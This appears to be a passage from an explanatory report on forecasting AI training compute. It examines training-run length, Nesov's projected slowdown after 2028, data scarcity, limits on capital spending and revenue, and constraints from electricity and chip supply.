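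Lengthening training runs cannot keep adding effective compute, because a developer that starts a run early is stuck with the chips and methods of that date, while a rival that waits can use better ones. Suppose chips and methods together improve by a factor q each year. A run of L years that has to finish on a fixed date then delivers effective compute in proportion to L / q^L, which is greatest when L = 1 / ln(q). Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, which makes q about 4 and the best length 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6 to 14 months. If runs keep lengthening at the same rate, leading developers would reach that length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

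Once training runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from 5× a year to about 3.6×, unless developers add chips faster to compensate. But the longest run worth doing also depends on the pace of progress. If chips and methods together improved only 2-fold a year, the best length would be about 17 months. A slowdown would therefore make longer runs worthwhile, and the one-time increase in length would offset a little of the lost growth.

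The share of chips given to the final run can also rise, but again only once. Before that run begins, developers also run trials at various scales, generate synthetic data, and train models that they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). If the final run used a fifth of a developer's research compute, giving it everything would leave nothing for experiments and would multiply training compute by five, which equals one year's growth at the recent pace.

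Even if world chip production doesn't rise, a developer can get more chips by taking them from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power was quadrupling each year, while the world's tripled. If the two companies started at 20% and kept outgrowing the world's supply at that rate, they would have about 80% of it within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the supply itself. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that the gap in growth rates remained in November 2026, with Anthropic's spending on compute growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

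A one-off gain saves more time when compute is growing more slowly. Multiplying compute by 2.5 equals about seven months of growth when compute grows fivefold a year, and nearly three years of growth when it grows 1.4-fold a year.

### Nesov's calculation

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, combined several of these pieces in his 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028*. He tracks the largest training systems and assumes that each run lasts three and a half months at 40% of peak speed.

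| Year | Training system | Operations per second | Largest run (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips (GPT-4) | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ | not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 1 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁶ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁷ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | projected | 1.5 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁸ | $140 billion |

From 2022 to 2026, the speed of these systems grows about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Their cost grows 2.35-fold a year, and on that path a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers $140 billion borderline plausible, but doubts that anyone could pay $770 billion unless AI had become far more capable by then. How large such budgets can get depends on revenue and investors, but his calculation assumes only that they stop growing after 2028.

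At that point growth falls from 3.55× a year to the 1.4× that price-performance provides. Training systems grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4× a year, another 2,000-fold increase takes between 22 and 23 years (1.4^22.6 ≈ 2,000), until about 2050. The drop is sharper than in the frozen-budget column above because Nesov prices a newly built system each time and doesn't add new purchases to an existing stock.

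The first half of the projection has held up. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data center in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, somewhat more than Nesov's 2026 system. The projection for 2028 looks less likely to hold. That system would need the equivalent of about 15 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028. The comparison is loose because developers can spread a training run over several sites, but Nesov wrote in the discussion below the essay that a system of that size might not arrive until 2029 to 2031.

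The 2050 date is most sensitive to how fast price-performance improves. Epoch AI's newer estimate is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Using 49% shortens the roughly 22 years to 19, while 36% gives 25 years and 66% gives 15. Price-performance improved unevenly over the period the estimate covers, barely moving until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate counts only the price of the chips, while Nesov also counts buildings and networking.

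### Chip margins, factory output and the revision to 2045

Readers of the essay raised two main objections. One was that Nvidia charges far more for its chips than they cost to make, so the same budget would buy much more compute if competition removed that margin. Nesov replied that the avoidable margin is at most about 60% of what a training system costs, so removing it would save 2.8 years out of 22.5. Google, which designs its own chips, already avoids much of it. And if margins fell before 2030, the extra compute would arrive while growth was still fast, which would increase the contrast with the slower decades that follow. The reply's arithmetic is convincing because removing the margin would be a one-time gain.

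The other objection came from a commenter who started from factories instead of budgets and split training compute into three factors: computation per unit of chip area, the area that factories produce, and the share of it used in a single run. These grew 1.35×, 1.65× and 1.5× a year, which multiplies to about 3.3×, close to Nesov's 3.55×. The share must eventually stop rising. The commenter guessed that chip area would then grow 1.3× a year and computation per unit of area 1.2×, or 1.56× in total. That would slow growth to a little over a third of its earlier pace, which is still severe but milder than Nesov's slowdown.

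Nesov then revised his assumption that budgets would stay flat. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in today's money, and 25 years later the largest technology companies could each afford about $80 billion a year. He supposed that the biggest AI companies of 2050 might likewise spend three times as much per year as the largest projects of the late 2020s cost, and put two years of that spending into one training system. Such a system would cost $840 billion, and the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045. Budgets would grow 1.1-fold a year and price-performance 1.4-fold, so compute would grow about 1.55-fold a year, nearly the same as the estimate from factory output.

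That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the commenter said that 1.3× and 1.2× might be too optimistic, and both calculations assume that chips will keep improving for two decades. Another reader questioned that assumption because chip designers fund research from sales. If spending on chips levels off, their research budgets may too, and improvement could slow to almost nothing. Nesov replied that he was using the historical rate as an anchor, without much confidence in it, and agreed that the slowdown would be worse if the trend broke. Compute would then come close to the linear path.

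He imagined a painful contraction in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower base, rather than a smooth curve. The projection is conditional on AI not transforming the economy first, which he could not rule out but was not forecasting. In a later comment, Nesov describes a gradual slowdown, with tenfold growth in model size taking one year in 2025–2026, two years in 2026–2028 and four in 2028–2032.

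### When there is not enough text

Nesov adds that the second 2,000-fold increase would buy less than the first, because developers will run short of text to train on. The text a model needs grows with the square root of compute, if developers enlarge model and data together. Models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token need more text still. For a model that uses one parameter in 32, Nesov estimates that the best ratio is about 240 tokens per active parameter. (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which its developer also wanted to be cheap to run, had about 670.)

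At that ratio, his 2028 training run would need 1,400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI has estimated the supply of high-quality text at 300 trillion tokens and projected that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. In the experiments Nesov cites, using the same text about five times was nearly as good as having five times as much, and there was still some benefit up to about 15 times. The 2028 run would barely have enough data with 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times. Another 2,000-fold increase in compute would require 45 times as much text.

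Unlike slower compute growth, this lowers b itself. Under the DeepMind scaling law described earlier, ten times the compute removes 29% of the avoidable loss for a model like Chinchilla if the developer can enlarge both model and data. If the data is fixed and all the extra compute goes into a larger model, the same increase removes 18%, and the next tenfold increase removes only 10%. A forecaster who assumes a constant b through 2050 therefore assumes that developers will find something to replace ordinary text.

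Reinforcement learning may already offer a way around the shortage of human writing, since it needs little new text. In 2025 Nesov doubted that it did much more than bring out abilities a model already had, and expected the question to be mostly settled by 2028. Reasoning models have since kept up their faster pace on the ECI, which is evidence against that doubt. But it is still unclear how reinforcement learning will scale over another factor of 2,000, and the shortage still limits what the older kind of training can add.

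## Estimating how long spending can keep growing

Nesov assumes that budgets stop growing because he doubts that anyone could pay for the next, larger system. A forecaster can instead calculate how long spending can keep growing from its current level, its growth rate, and the largest share of economic output it could plausibly take. Most of the disagreement is about that share.

### From a trend to a date

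Let S be yearly spending, which grows by a factor g each year, and Y yearly output, which grows by a factor h. Spending reaches a share m of output after t years, where

t = ln(m × Y / S) / ln(g / h)

For S, forecasters often use capital spending, the money companies spend on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. The market-research firm TrendForce tracks it for nine cloud companies, five American (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and four Chinese (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). According to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026), TrendForce expects these companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, with a further 60% increase in 2027 to about $1.53 trillion.

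The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output at $126.3 trillion in 2026 and $131.9 trillion in 2027, at market exchange rates. The nine companies' spending rises from 0.76% of world output in 2026 to 1.16% in 2027. The IMF's forecast for 2031 implies that world output will grow by about 4.7% a year from 2027 to 2031, including inflation. The table shows how many years after 2027 the companies' spending would take to reach three larger shares of world output.

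| Growth in spending per year | 3% of world output | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0 years | 15.8 years | 22.5 years |
| 40% | 3.3 | 7.4 | 10.6 |
| 60% (forecast for 2027) | 2.2 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| 100% (roughly the 2026 rate) | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.7 |

If spending grows 60% a year, it passes 3% of world output in 2029 and 10% in 2032. The choice of ceiling matters less when spending grows quickly. Raising the ceiling from 3% to 25% of world output adds five years of growth at 60% a year, but more than fifteen at 20%.

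Not all of this money goes into AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and every cloud company still buys ordinary servers. TrendForce expects worldwide revenue from AI servers to be about $479 billion in 2026 and nearly $920 billion in 2027. These figures exclude buildings and power equipment but include servers sold to other buyers. If AI accounts for only 60% of the nine companies' spending in 2027, each date in the 60% row becomes 1.2 years later.

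Spending also grows faster than the number of servers bought. TrendForce expects AI server shipments to rise by almost 36% in 2027 and revenue to rise by more than 90%, which implies that the average server will cost about 40% more. Part of the increase pays for more powerful systems, but TrendForce also attributes it to shortages, especially of memory. A forecaster who converts dollars into compute at last year's prices will overestimate how much compute the money buys.

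The formula's weakest assumption is constant growth, because TrendForce's figures already show a slowdown from 106% to a forecast 60% in 2027. If the growth rate kept shrinking in the same proportion, it would be 34% in 2028, 19% in 2029 and 6% by 2031. Spending would then peak at about 1.8% of world output and never reach 3%. Two growth rates are weak evidence for that pattern, and TrendForce had recently raised its 2027 forecast from 50%. But the example shows that spending can stop growing well before it reaches any ceiling.

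### What the American buildout would cost

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for a Brookings Institution conference in September, Columbia Business School economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates costs from individual sites instead of extending a trend. He prices a 200-megawatt AI campus at about $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt (GW). The computing equipment costs about $5.6 billion, the building $2.2 billion and the power connections $0.4 billion.

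He projects that developers will complete 183 GW in the United States by 2032 and another 118 GW later. Completing the first 183 GW and doing early work on the later projects would cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year. In his March draft, he used the same cost per gigawatt but estimated an average of 2.8%. The result depends heavily on how many planned projects are completed, and he assumes that developers will never finish a further 227 GW.

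Even the earlier figure was higher than the figures for the investment booms he compares it with. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) gives his latest averages for railroads and telecommunications. The figures for electricity and highways come from the March draft.

| Buildout | Years | Average share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1870–1890 | 2.24% |
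| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecommunications and fiber | 1996–2003 | 1.10% |
| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 3.63% |

Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings in October that he had assembled the historical figures on different bases, and that the railroad figure may be too low because it omits locomotives and rolling stock. Chips and other computing equipment, a data center's closest equivalent to rolling stock, make up about two thirds of the AI figure. Without them, the AI buildout would average about 1.2% of GDP, roughly half the railroads' share.

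His projection also implies that spending will grow much more slowly than it has recently. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $381 billion in 2025, $755 billion in 2026 and an estimated $1.09 trillion in 2027. If all of that counted towards the $10.3 trillion, about $8.1 trillion would remain for the following five years, and spending would need to grow by only about 13% a year from 2028 to reach the total. This is a rough check, because the five companies also build abroad and buy things unrelated to AI, while other developers pay for some American sites. Still, spending growth could slow sharply before 2030 even if this becomes the largest investment boom in American history by this measure.

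### What sets the maximum share

For comparison, NASA's whole budget peaked at about 0.7% of US GDP in the mid-1960s, during the Apollo program. American military spending reached roughly 40% of GDP in the Second World War, when the government rationed consumer goods and told factories what to make. Private investors have never put anything like that share into one technology. A forecaster who caps AI spending at 25% of GDP is therefore assuming either a wartime level of government direction or an economy that AI has already transformed.

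Revenue is the most important limit on private spending. Suppose capital spending levels off at $1.5 trillion a year. Once equipment wears out as fast as companies buy it, customers have to pay $1.5 trillion a year to cover replacements, plus enough to cover electricity, staff and profit.

Sales are far below that but growing very fast. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026. It had tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and then grown 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. The two companies' revenue would pass $1.5 trillion in early 2029 if it kept tripling every year, in mid-2030 if it doubled every year, and in 2033 if it grew by 50% a year. These dates may be too late because cloud companies also earn money from AI in other ways, such as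 through better advertising, or too early because AI developers can't spend everything they earn on compute.

You and Bye calculate that if the two companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast. They argue that within six years either the growth slows or AI has dramatically reshaped the economy. The recent acceleration may come from coding agents, which became much more useful in late 2025, and it may fade as the surge after ChatGPT's launch did. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after that launch and then only threefold in 2024.

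They also distinguish revenue that comes from better models from revenue that comes from more people using existing ones. The second kind grows more slowly after a few years. The spending ceiling therefore depends partly on the slowdown it is used to predict. If compute grows more slowly and models improve less each year, revenue depends more on new users, and investors have less reason to pay for the next round of growth.

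The largest American technology companies could once pay for growth out of their own income, but until revenue catches up with spending, they need lenders or investors to cover the difference. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that these companies' capital investment exceeded their earnings from operations for the first time in the third quarter of 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five biggest spenders will invest over $800 billion in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020. That would be the first full year in which their investment exceeds their operating cash flow.

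The credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings forecasts that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX will all have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and it does not expect a recovery until 2029 (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*). Its models generally assume that revenue growth will pick up and spending growth will moderate from 2028. Rating agencies' expectations affect how cheaply these companies can borrow.

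How much lenders will tolerate depends partly on what they can recover if a project fails. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft estimates that debt often covers 70 to 80% of the cost of data center buildings and power equipment. Lenders have begun to accept chips as security too, but chips lose value much faster than buildings or aircraft. A few tenants also rent most of the space, so trouble at one of them could affect many loans. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a January bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, judged the risks to the wider financial system moderate. It also noted that share prices had far outpaced debt prices, which suggests that shareholders were more optimistic than lenders. As companies rely more on debt, these more cautious lenders gain influence over how much the companies can build.

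AI spending also competes with other uses of capital and labor. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five companies' spending equalled 3.3% of American private fixed investment in 2022 and will equal about 19% in 2027. They warn that the ratio is approximate because the companies report worldwide spending. All private fixed investment is less than 18% of US GDP, so AI spending of 10% of GDP would take more than half of it. Builders of homes and factories would have to give up workers and materials, or households would have to consume less. Either way, construction costs and interest rates would probably rise, and each dollar would buy less compute.

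Measuring spending as a share of world output understates how hard it would be to concentrate that spending in one country. In 2027, 3% of world output would be about $4 trillion, which would equal 12% of US GDP if all of it went into American sites. Spending at that level would have to spread to other countries or strain the American economy far more than the railroads did.

Voters and governments can lower the ceiling on spending at any time. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, wanted to pause construction of new data centers. Governments could also raise the ceiling, as they did for the Apollo program, if they came to see AI as a matter of national security. No formula predicts these decisions well, so forecasters can at most try several ceilings and see how much the estimated date of the slowdown changes.

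The financial evidence suggests that spending growth will slow noticeably between 2028 and 2030, when spending is between 1.5% and 3% of world output. If this estimate is wrong, it will most likely be because revenue kept tripling.

### How forecasting models have handled the ceiling

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, was for several years the best-known model of AI timelines. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it might take to train a transformative AI system, and then asked when somebody could afford it. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. After that, spending would grow only as fast as that economy.

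On those assumptions, spending reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s. But the cost of training leading models has recently grown 3.5-fold a year, rather than the 1.4-fold Cotra assumed. At that rate, the cost of a run would rise from $1 billion to 1% of US GDP in less than five years. Total capital spending has already passed 1% of US GDP, but this does not contradict her ceiling, which applied to a single training run. Forecasters who adopt her 1% need to check whether they are applying it to one run or to total spending.

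Cotra and Nesov both fix the ceiling in advance. GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, instead works out how much spending would be worthwhile. It links three calculations:

1. Investment buys chips and better algorithms, which increase effective compute.
2. More effective compute lets AI take over a larger share of the tasks in the economy.
3. Automation raises output, and a decision-maker chooses how much of that output to consume and how much to invest in further automation.

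In the GATE model, the optimal investment is trillions of dollars a year from the start, many times what companies were spending when the model appeared in 2025. If AI will eventually do most work, getting there sooner is worth giving up a good deal of consumption now. On this view, actual spending is too low, and the economy could afford to spend far more.

Critics doubt the result partly because the decision-maker in the basic version of GATE knows in advance how much compute full automation takes and that the investment will pay off. Real investors face a wide range of outcomes and may finance equipment that is obsolete before demand arrives. The decision-maker also counts gains to the whole economy, whereas a company counts only what it can charge for, and competition may pass most of the benefit to customers. Critics also question whether enough compute would automate every kind of work,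 including physical work. These objections are convincing against GATE as a forecast of spending, but weaker against the narrower claim that the returns could justify much more investment if the technology works as assumed.

Wachter and Wachter infer what companies must believe from what they actually invest, whereas GATE derives the best level of investment from the technology. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the best amount of capital for the AI sector is proportional to the sector's productivity, so when productivity jumps, companies have far too little capital and rush to catch up. To justify the spending expected for 2027, productivity has to rise by a factor of about 2.7.

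This explains fast growth in spending without implying that it will continue. Once companies have built up the capital that the higher productivity justifies, they need only replace what wears out, and spending grows again only if productivity jumps again. The two economists therefore consider further jumps, each with a 50% chance a year over a two-year window. Their scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030, with AI making up 8 to 39% of the economy. The estimates assume that companies are investing rationally. Railroad investors in the 19th century and telecommunications companies in the 1990s also spent as if they expected large profits, and many were wrong.

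### Whether AI could raise its own ceiling

All the dates so far assume that the world economy grows at an ordinary pace. The main objection is that AI may speed up that growth. If output grows faster, a fixed share of it buys more compute every year, the better AI that results raises output further, and the limit on spending keeps rising.

Epoch AI gives a simple version of the mechanism. A developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Let T be the compute used to train the model and I the compute used to run it. The argument needs two assumptions. With the same model, twice as much running compute produces twice the output. And ten times the training compute makes the model so much more efficient that it needs 10ᶜ times less running compute for the same work. Together they give

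output = constant × I × Tᶜ

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, a developer with twice as many chips can double both T and I, and output quadruples. People do not scale this way, because society has to train every worker separately.

If AI made the chips and all output went into making more of them, each doubling of the chip stock would eventually double training compute, and the growth rate itself would rise by a factor of 2ᶜ. Compute would then grow faster than exponentially, whereas the spending ceiling implies a slowdown.

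Epoch AI calls this a toy model and lists its weaknesses. Training compute can replace running compute only over a few orders of magnitude, so the increasing returns eventually run out. The model also ignores falling prices. If AI produces four times as much software or advice, customers will probably pay less for each unit, so the revenue available for new chips will rise less than fourfold.

Two of its other assumptions, that chips never wear out and that nobody consumes anything, matter even more for spending. Suppose compute produces all of an economy's output, people reinvest a tenth of that output, and 30% of the chips wear out each year, as GATE assumes. Each dollar of hardware then has to produce $3 of output a year to keep the stock from shrinking. If only 15% of the chips wear out, each dollar has to produce $1.50. Short-lived equipment makes the loop much harder to start, although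 very capable AI might produce more than $3 a year per dollar of hardware.

The most serious bottleneck is work that AI cannot speed up. Suppose AI makes a share a of all work m times faster, and the economy needs the remaining work in fixed proportion. Even if everyone whose job AI takes over moves to the remaining work, output rises only by a factor of

1 / (1 − a + a/m)

If AI does half of all work ten times faster, output rises by 82%. Even if it does that half infinitely fast, output only doubles. At 90% of all work, the limit is a tenfold rise, so the limit depends heavily on the last few tasks. Wachter and Wachter cite research by Kording and Marinescu in which physical production and intelligence depend on each other in this way, and growth from AI eventually reaches a limit. They consider the strength of that dependence highly uncertain. The formula behind these figures probably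 exaggerates it over long periods, because businesses redesign their work to need less of whatever is scarce. They have less room to do so over a few years. Power plants and chip factories also take years to build, however much money is available.

To estimate how much economic growth it would take to sustain the old trend, suppose spending stays at a fixed share of world output and each dollar buys 49% more computation each year. The table compares the resulting gains with those from the 3.3-fold annual growth in the world's AI computing capacity between 2022 and 2025.

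| World economic growth, after inflation | Growth in compute bought per year | Yearly gain from compute, relative to 3.3× growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (IMF forecast for 2026, at market exchange rates) | 1.53× | 36% |
| 10% | 1.64× | 41% |
| 30% | 1.94× | 55% |
| 121% | 3.3× | 100% |

An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in less than three years, which no large economy has ever done. Even at that rate, compute would contribute only a little over half as much to progress as it did before spending reached its ceiling. To restore the old pace through economic growth alone, world output would have to more than double every year. At any lower growth rate, the ceiling would rise more slowly than spending has been rising.

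The same is true of the dates. If AI raised world output by 58% by 2030, Wachter and Wachter's highest figure for extra growth, spending growing 60% a year would reach a given share of output about a year later. If AI raised output by 5%, the delay would be about six weeks.

The objection is more convincing if AI raises the maximum share as well as output. In Wachter and Wachter's most extreme scenario, AI makes up 39% of the economy by 2030. A sector that large could invest 10% of GDP by spending about a quarter of its output on hardware, without lenders taking unusual risks. In the present economy, a 10% share would require moving a huge amount of resources from everything else. AI could also make chips improve faster than the constant 49% a year used in the table.

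World growth figures show no sign of such a change yet. The IMF's October forecast, reported in Times of Oman's *IMF projects global economic growth of 3.1% in 2026* (2026), is for world growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, compared with an average of 3.3% from 2008 to 2017. Building data centers adds to output during construction, whether or not anyone finds the AI useful, so a small rise in these figures would not show that the loop had started. Growth in output per worker across many industries that buy AI would be better evidence. If spending grew by 60% a year, it would reach 10% of world output in about five years, so the growth in output per worker would have to appear within that time to come first.

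## Estimating the limits set by electricity, chip output and construction time

Investors can agree to pay for a data center long before anyone can supply its electricity and chips. A forecaster therefore also needs to estimate how much power and how many chips will be available in a given year, and how long new supply takes to build.

### Converting power into compute

A watt is one joule of energy per second, so

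training compute = power × operations per joule × run time × utilization

Operations per joule here means the chips' peak speed divided by the site's total power draw, including cooling and networking. Utilization is the share of that peak speed the training run achieves.

Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, provides a check on the formula. Meta trained it for 72 days on 16,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that each H100 needs about 1,700 watts, including supporting equipment and cooling, so the whole cluster needed about 27 megawatts. At 16-bit precision, each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 590 billion per joule. Running at full speed for 72 days, the cluster would have performed about 10²⁶ operations. Training used 4 × 10²⁵, so utilization was about 40%.

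Newer chips perform more operations per joule. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is 1,120 watts per H100-equivalent, or 1.8 trillion low-precision operations per joule. The table applies this efficiency to a one-gigawatt site, roughly the size of the largest now running, and to a tenth of the world's electricity.

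| | One-gigawatt site | A tenth of world electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1 GW | 300 GW |
| Operations per joule | 1.8 trillion | 1.8 trillion |
| Run time | 100 days | 100 days |
| Utilization | 40% | 40% |
| Training compute | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

The 300 GW is a rounded figure for a tenth of the world's electricity, averaged over the year. *AI Chokepoints*, an anonymous online summary that relays projections from the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts data center consumption at 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. This implies a world total of about 27,700 TWh, a tenth of which is about 320 GW. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which also draws on the IEA, assumes a total of 23,000 TWh, which gives about 260 GW.

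If training compute kept growing fivefold a year and all the growth had to come from using more power, a developer would go from one gigawatt to a tenth of the world's electricity, a 300-fold increase, in three and a half years. If chips also became 40% more efficient each year, that increase in power would take four and a half years. Uncertainty about the world's total electricity supply changes these estimates by less than two months.

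### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) is the best-known attempt to combine the physical constraints. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year, and the study estimates how large a training run each of four constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | What the range assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 to 45 GW, spread over sites across the United States |
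| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents available for training |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, including images and video |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | delays in passing results between chips |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's training, the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first limit on the size of training runs, followed by chip output.

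Its power estimate started from Llama 3.1:

1. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs 5,000 times as much compute.
2. Chips would be 4 times as efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic would double that, and runs would last 3 times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24.
3. The run would therefore need about 200 times Llama's 27 megawatts, or 6 GW.

Epoch AI expected American data centers to grow from 40 to 90 GW, with 30 GW of that for AI. It guessed that the best-supplied company would have a third of the AI capacity and could put 80% of its share into one training run. That gives 8 GW, only 2 GW more than the run would require. A single campus would probably reach only 1 to 5 GW, so developers would have to connect several sites.

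Latency is the least familiar of the four constraints. A model learns from its data in batches, one after another, and the chips have to exchange results many times during each batch. Each exchange takes a minimum time, however many chips there are. Larger models need more batches, so above some size a run cannot finish in a fixed period. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates this limit at around 2 × 10³¹ FLOP for a three-month run. With 2024 hardware, chips would start to spend much of their time waiting for data at a far smaller scale, around 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

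The lower threshold is now close. By the formula above, 100 days on Colossus 2, with its 1.5 million H100-equivalents, would deliver about 10²⁸ FLOP. But the lower threshold is also easier to raise than the upper one. If developers can enlarge batches as fast as one 2024 experiment suggested, training would remain efficient up to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

### How the power forecasts have moved

A year later, Epoch AI and EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, forecast that the largest training runs would draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Their method divides the growth in compute by whatever reduces the power needed:

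growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in run time)

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and run time 1.15-fold, power has to grow 2.8-fold a year, or 3.2-fold if runs stop getting longer. The limit on useful run length therefore increases the power needed, unless developers accept slower growth in compute. Epoch AI notes that the forecast covers demand, and that it is uncertain whether so much power can be supplied by 2030.

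The same work found that more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide and 50 GW in the United States was plausible by 2030, up from about 5 GW in the United States at the time. Epoch AI's 2024 study had allowed for 30 GW by 2030. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis put new American capacity at roughly 20 GW for 2026 alone. If most of that is for AI and the pace holds, the country will pass 50 GW in 2028, ahead of both estimates.

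EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centers of all kinds will use 9 to 17% of American electricity by 2030, compared with 4 to 5% now. This range is 60% higher than in EPRI's earlier scenarios. At the 2023 level of generation, it would mean an average draw of 43 to 81 GW. EPRI warns against treating announced capacity as a forecast of peak demand, because sites fill up gradually and some generate their own power. The same caution applies to the 183 GW in Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of construction costs.

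*AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects that AI will account for 1.2% of world electricity demand by 2030, or 2.4% if AI's consumption doubles every year. The second figure appears to be half what it should be. Epoch AI starts from 10 TWh in 2023 and calculates 640 TWh for 2030, but seven doublings give 1,280 TWh, or nearly 5% of its projected world total. That is still only about half of the 10% used in the example above.

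### Generating power on site and in orbit

The American grid is slow to expand. New transmission lines typically take about ten years, and new power plants have recently waited an average of five years for a connection. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, so developers have a reason to put generators beside the data center and avoid the wait for a connection.

AI companies can afford to build gas plants to power their chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with equipment to capture its carbon emissions. Even with carbon capture, building and running the plant would add only about 20% to the cost of the H100s it powered. That figure would rise to about 40% by 2030, because computation per dollar is growing faster than computation per joule, so each dollar's worth of chips needs more power every year.

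The main difficulty is getting the equipment. Latitude Media reports a backlog of orders for gas turbines, and Patel says that a large part of Google's 2026 capital spending is deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Gas plants also need pipelines, which the head of NextEra, the largest American utility, has named as a possible obstacle. The United States has built at this scale before. It added a net 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010, an average of 25 GW a year, which is slightly more than Patel's figure for new data centers in 2026.

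Orbital data centers, which are still a proposal, would run on sunlight instead of grid power. Elon Musk wants to put 100 GW a year into space by 2028 or 2029, according to Patel, who does not expect chips in orbit this decade.

In Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, buildings and power connections on the ground cost about $13 billion per gigawatt. Electricity at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Epoch AI assumed for data centers, adds about $4 billion over five years. To compete on cost, an orbital operator would need to launch, power and cool the same equipment for less than roughly $17 billion, with no technicians on hand to replace failed parts. The chips would cost at least as much as on the ground, and moving them to orbit would not relieve a chip shortage.

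### Where the chip supply is tight

An AI chip comes from several factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors by printing circuits onto silicon wafers in plants called fabs. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package using a process called CoWoS. According to Epoch AI, the processor leaves its production line about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and is packaged about 8 weeks before shipping.

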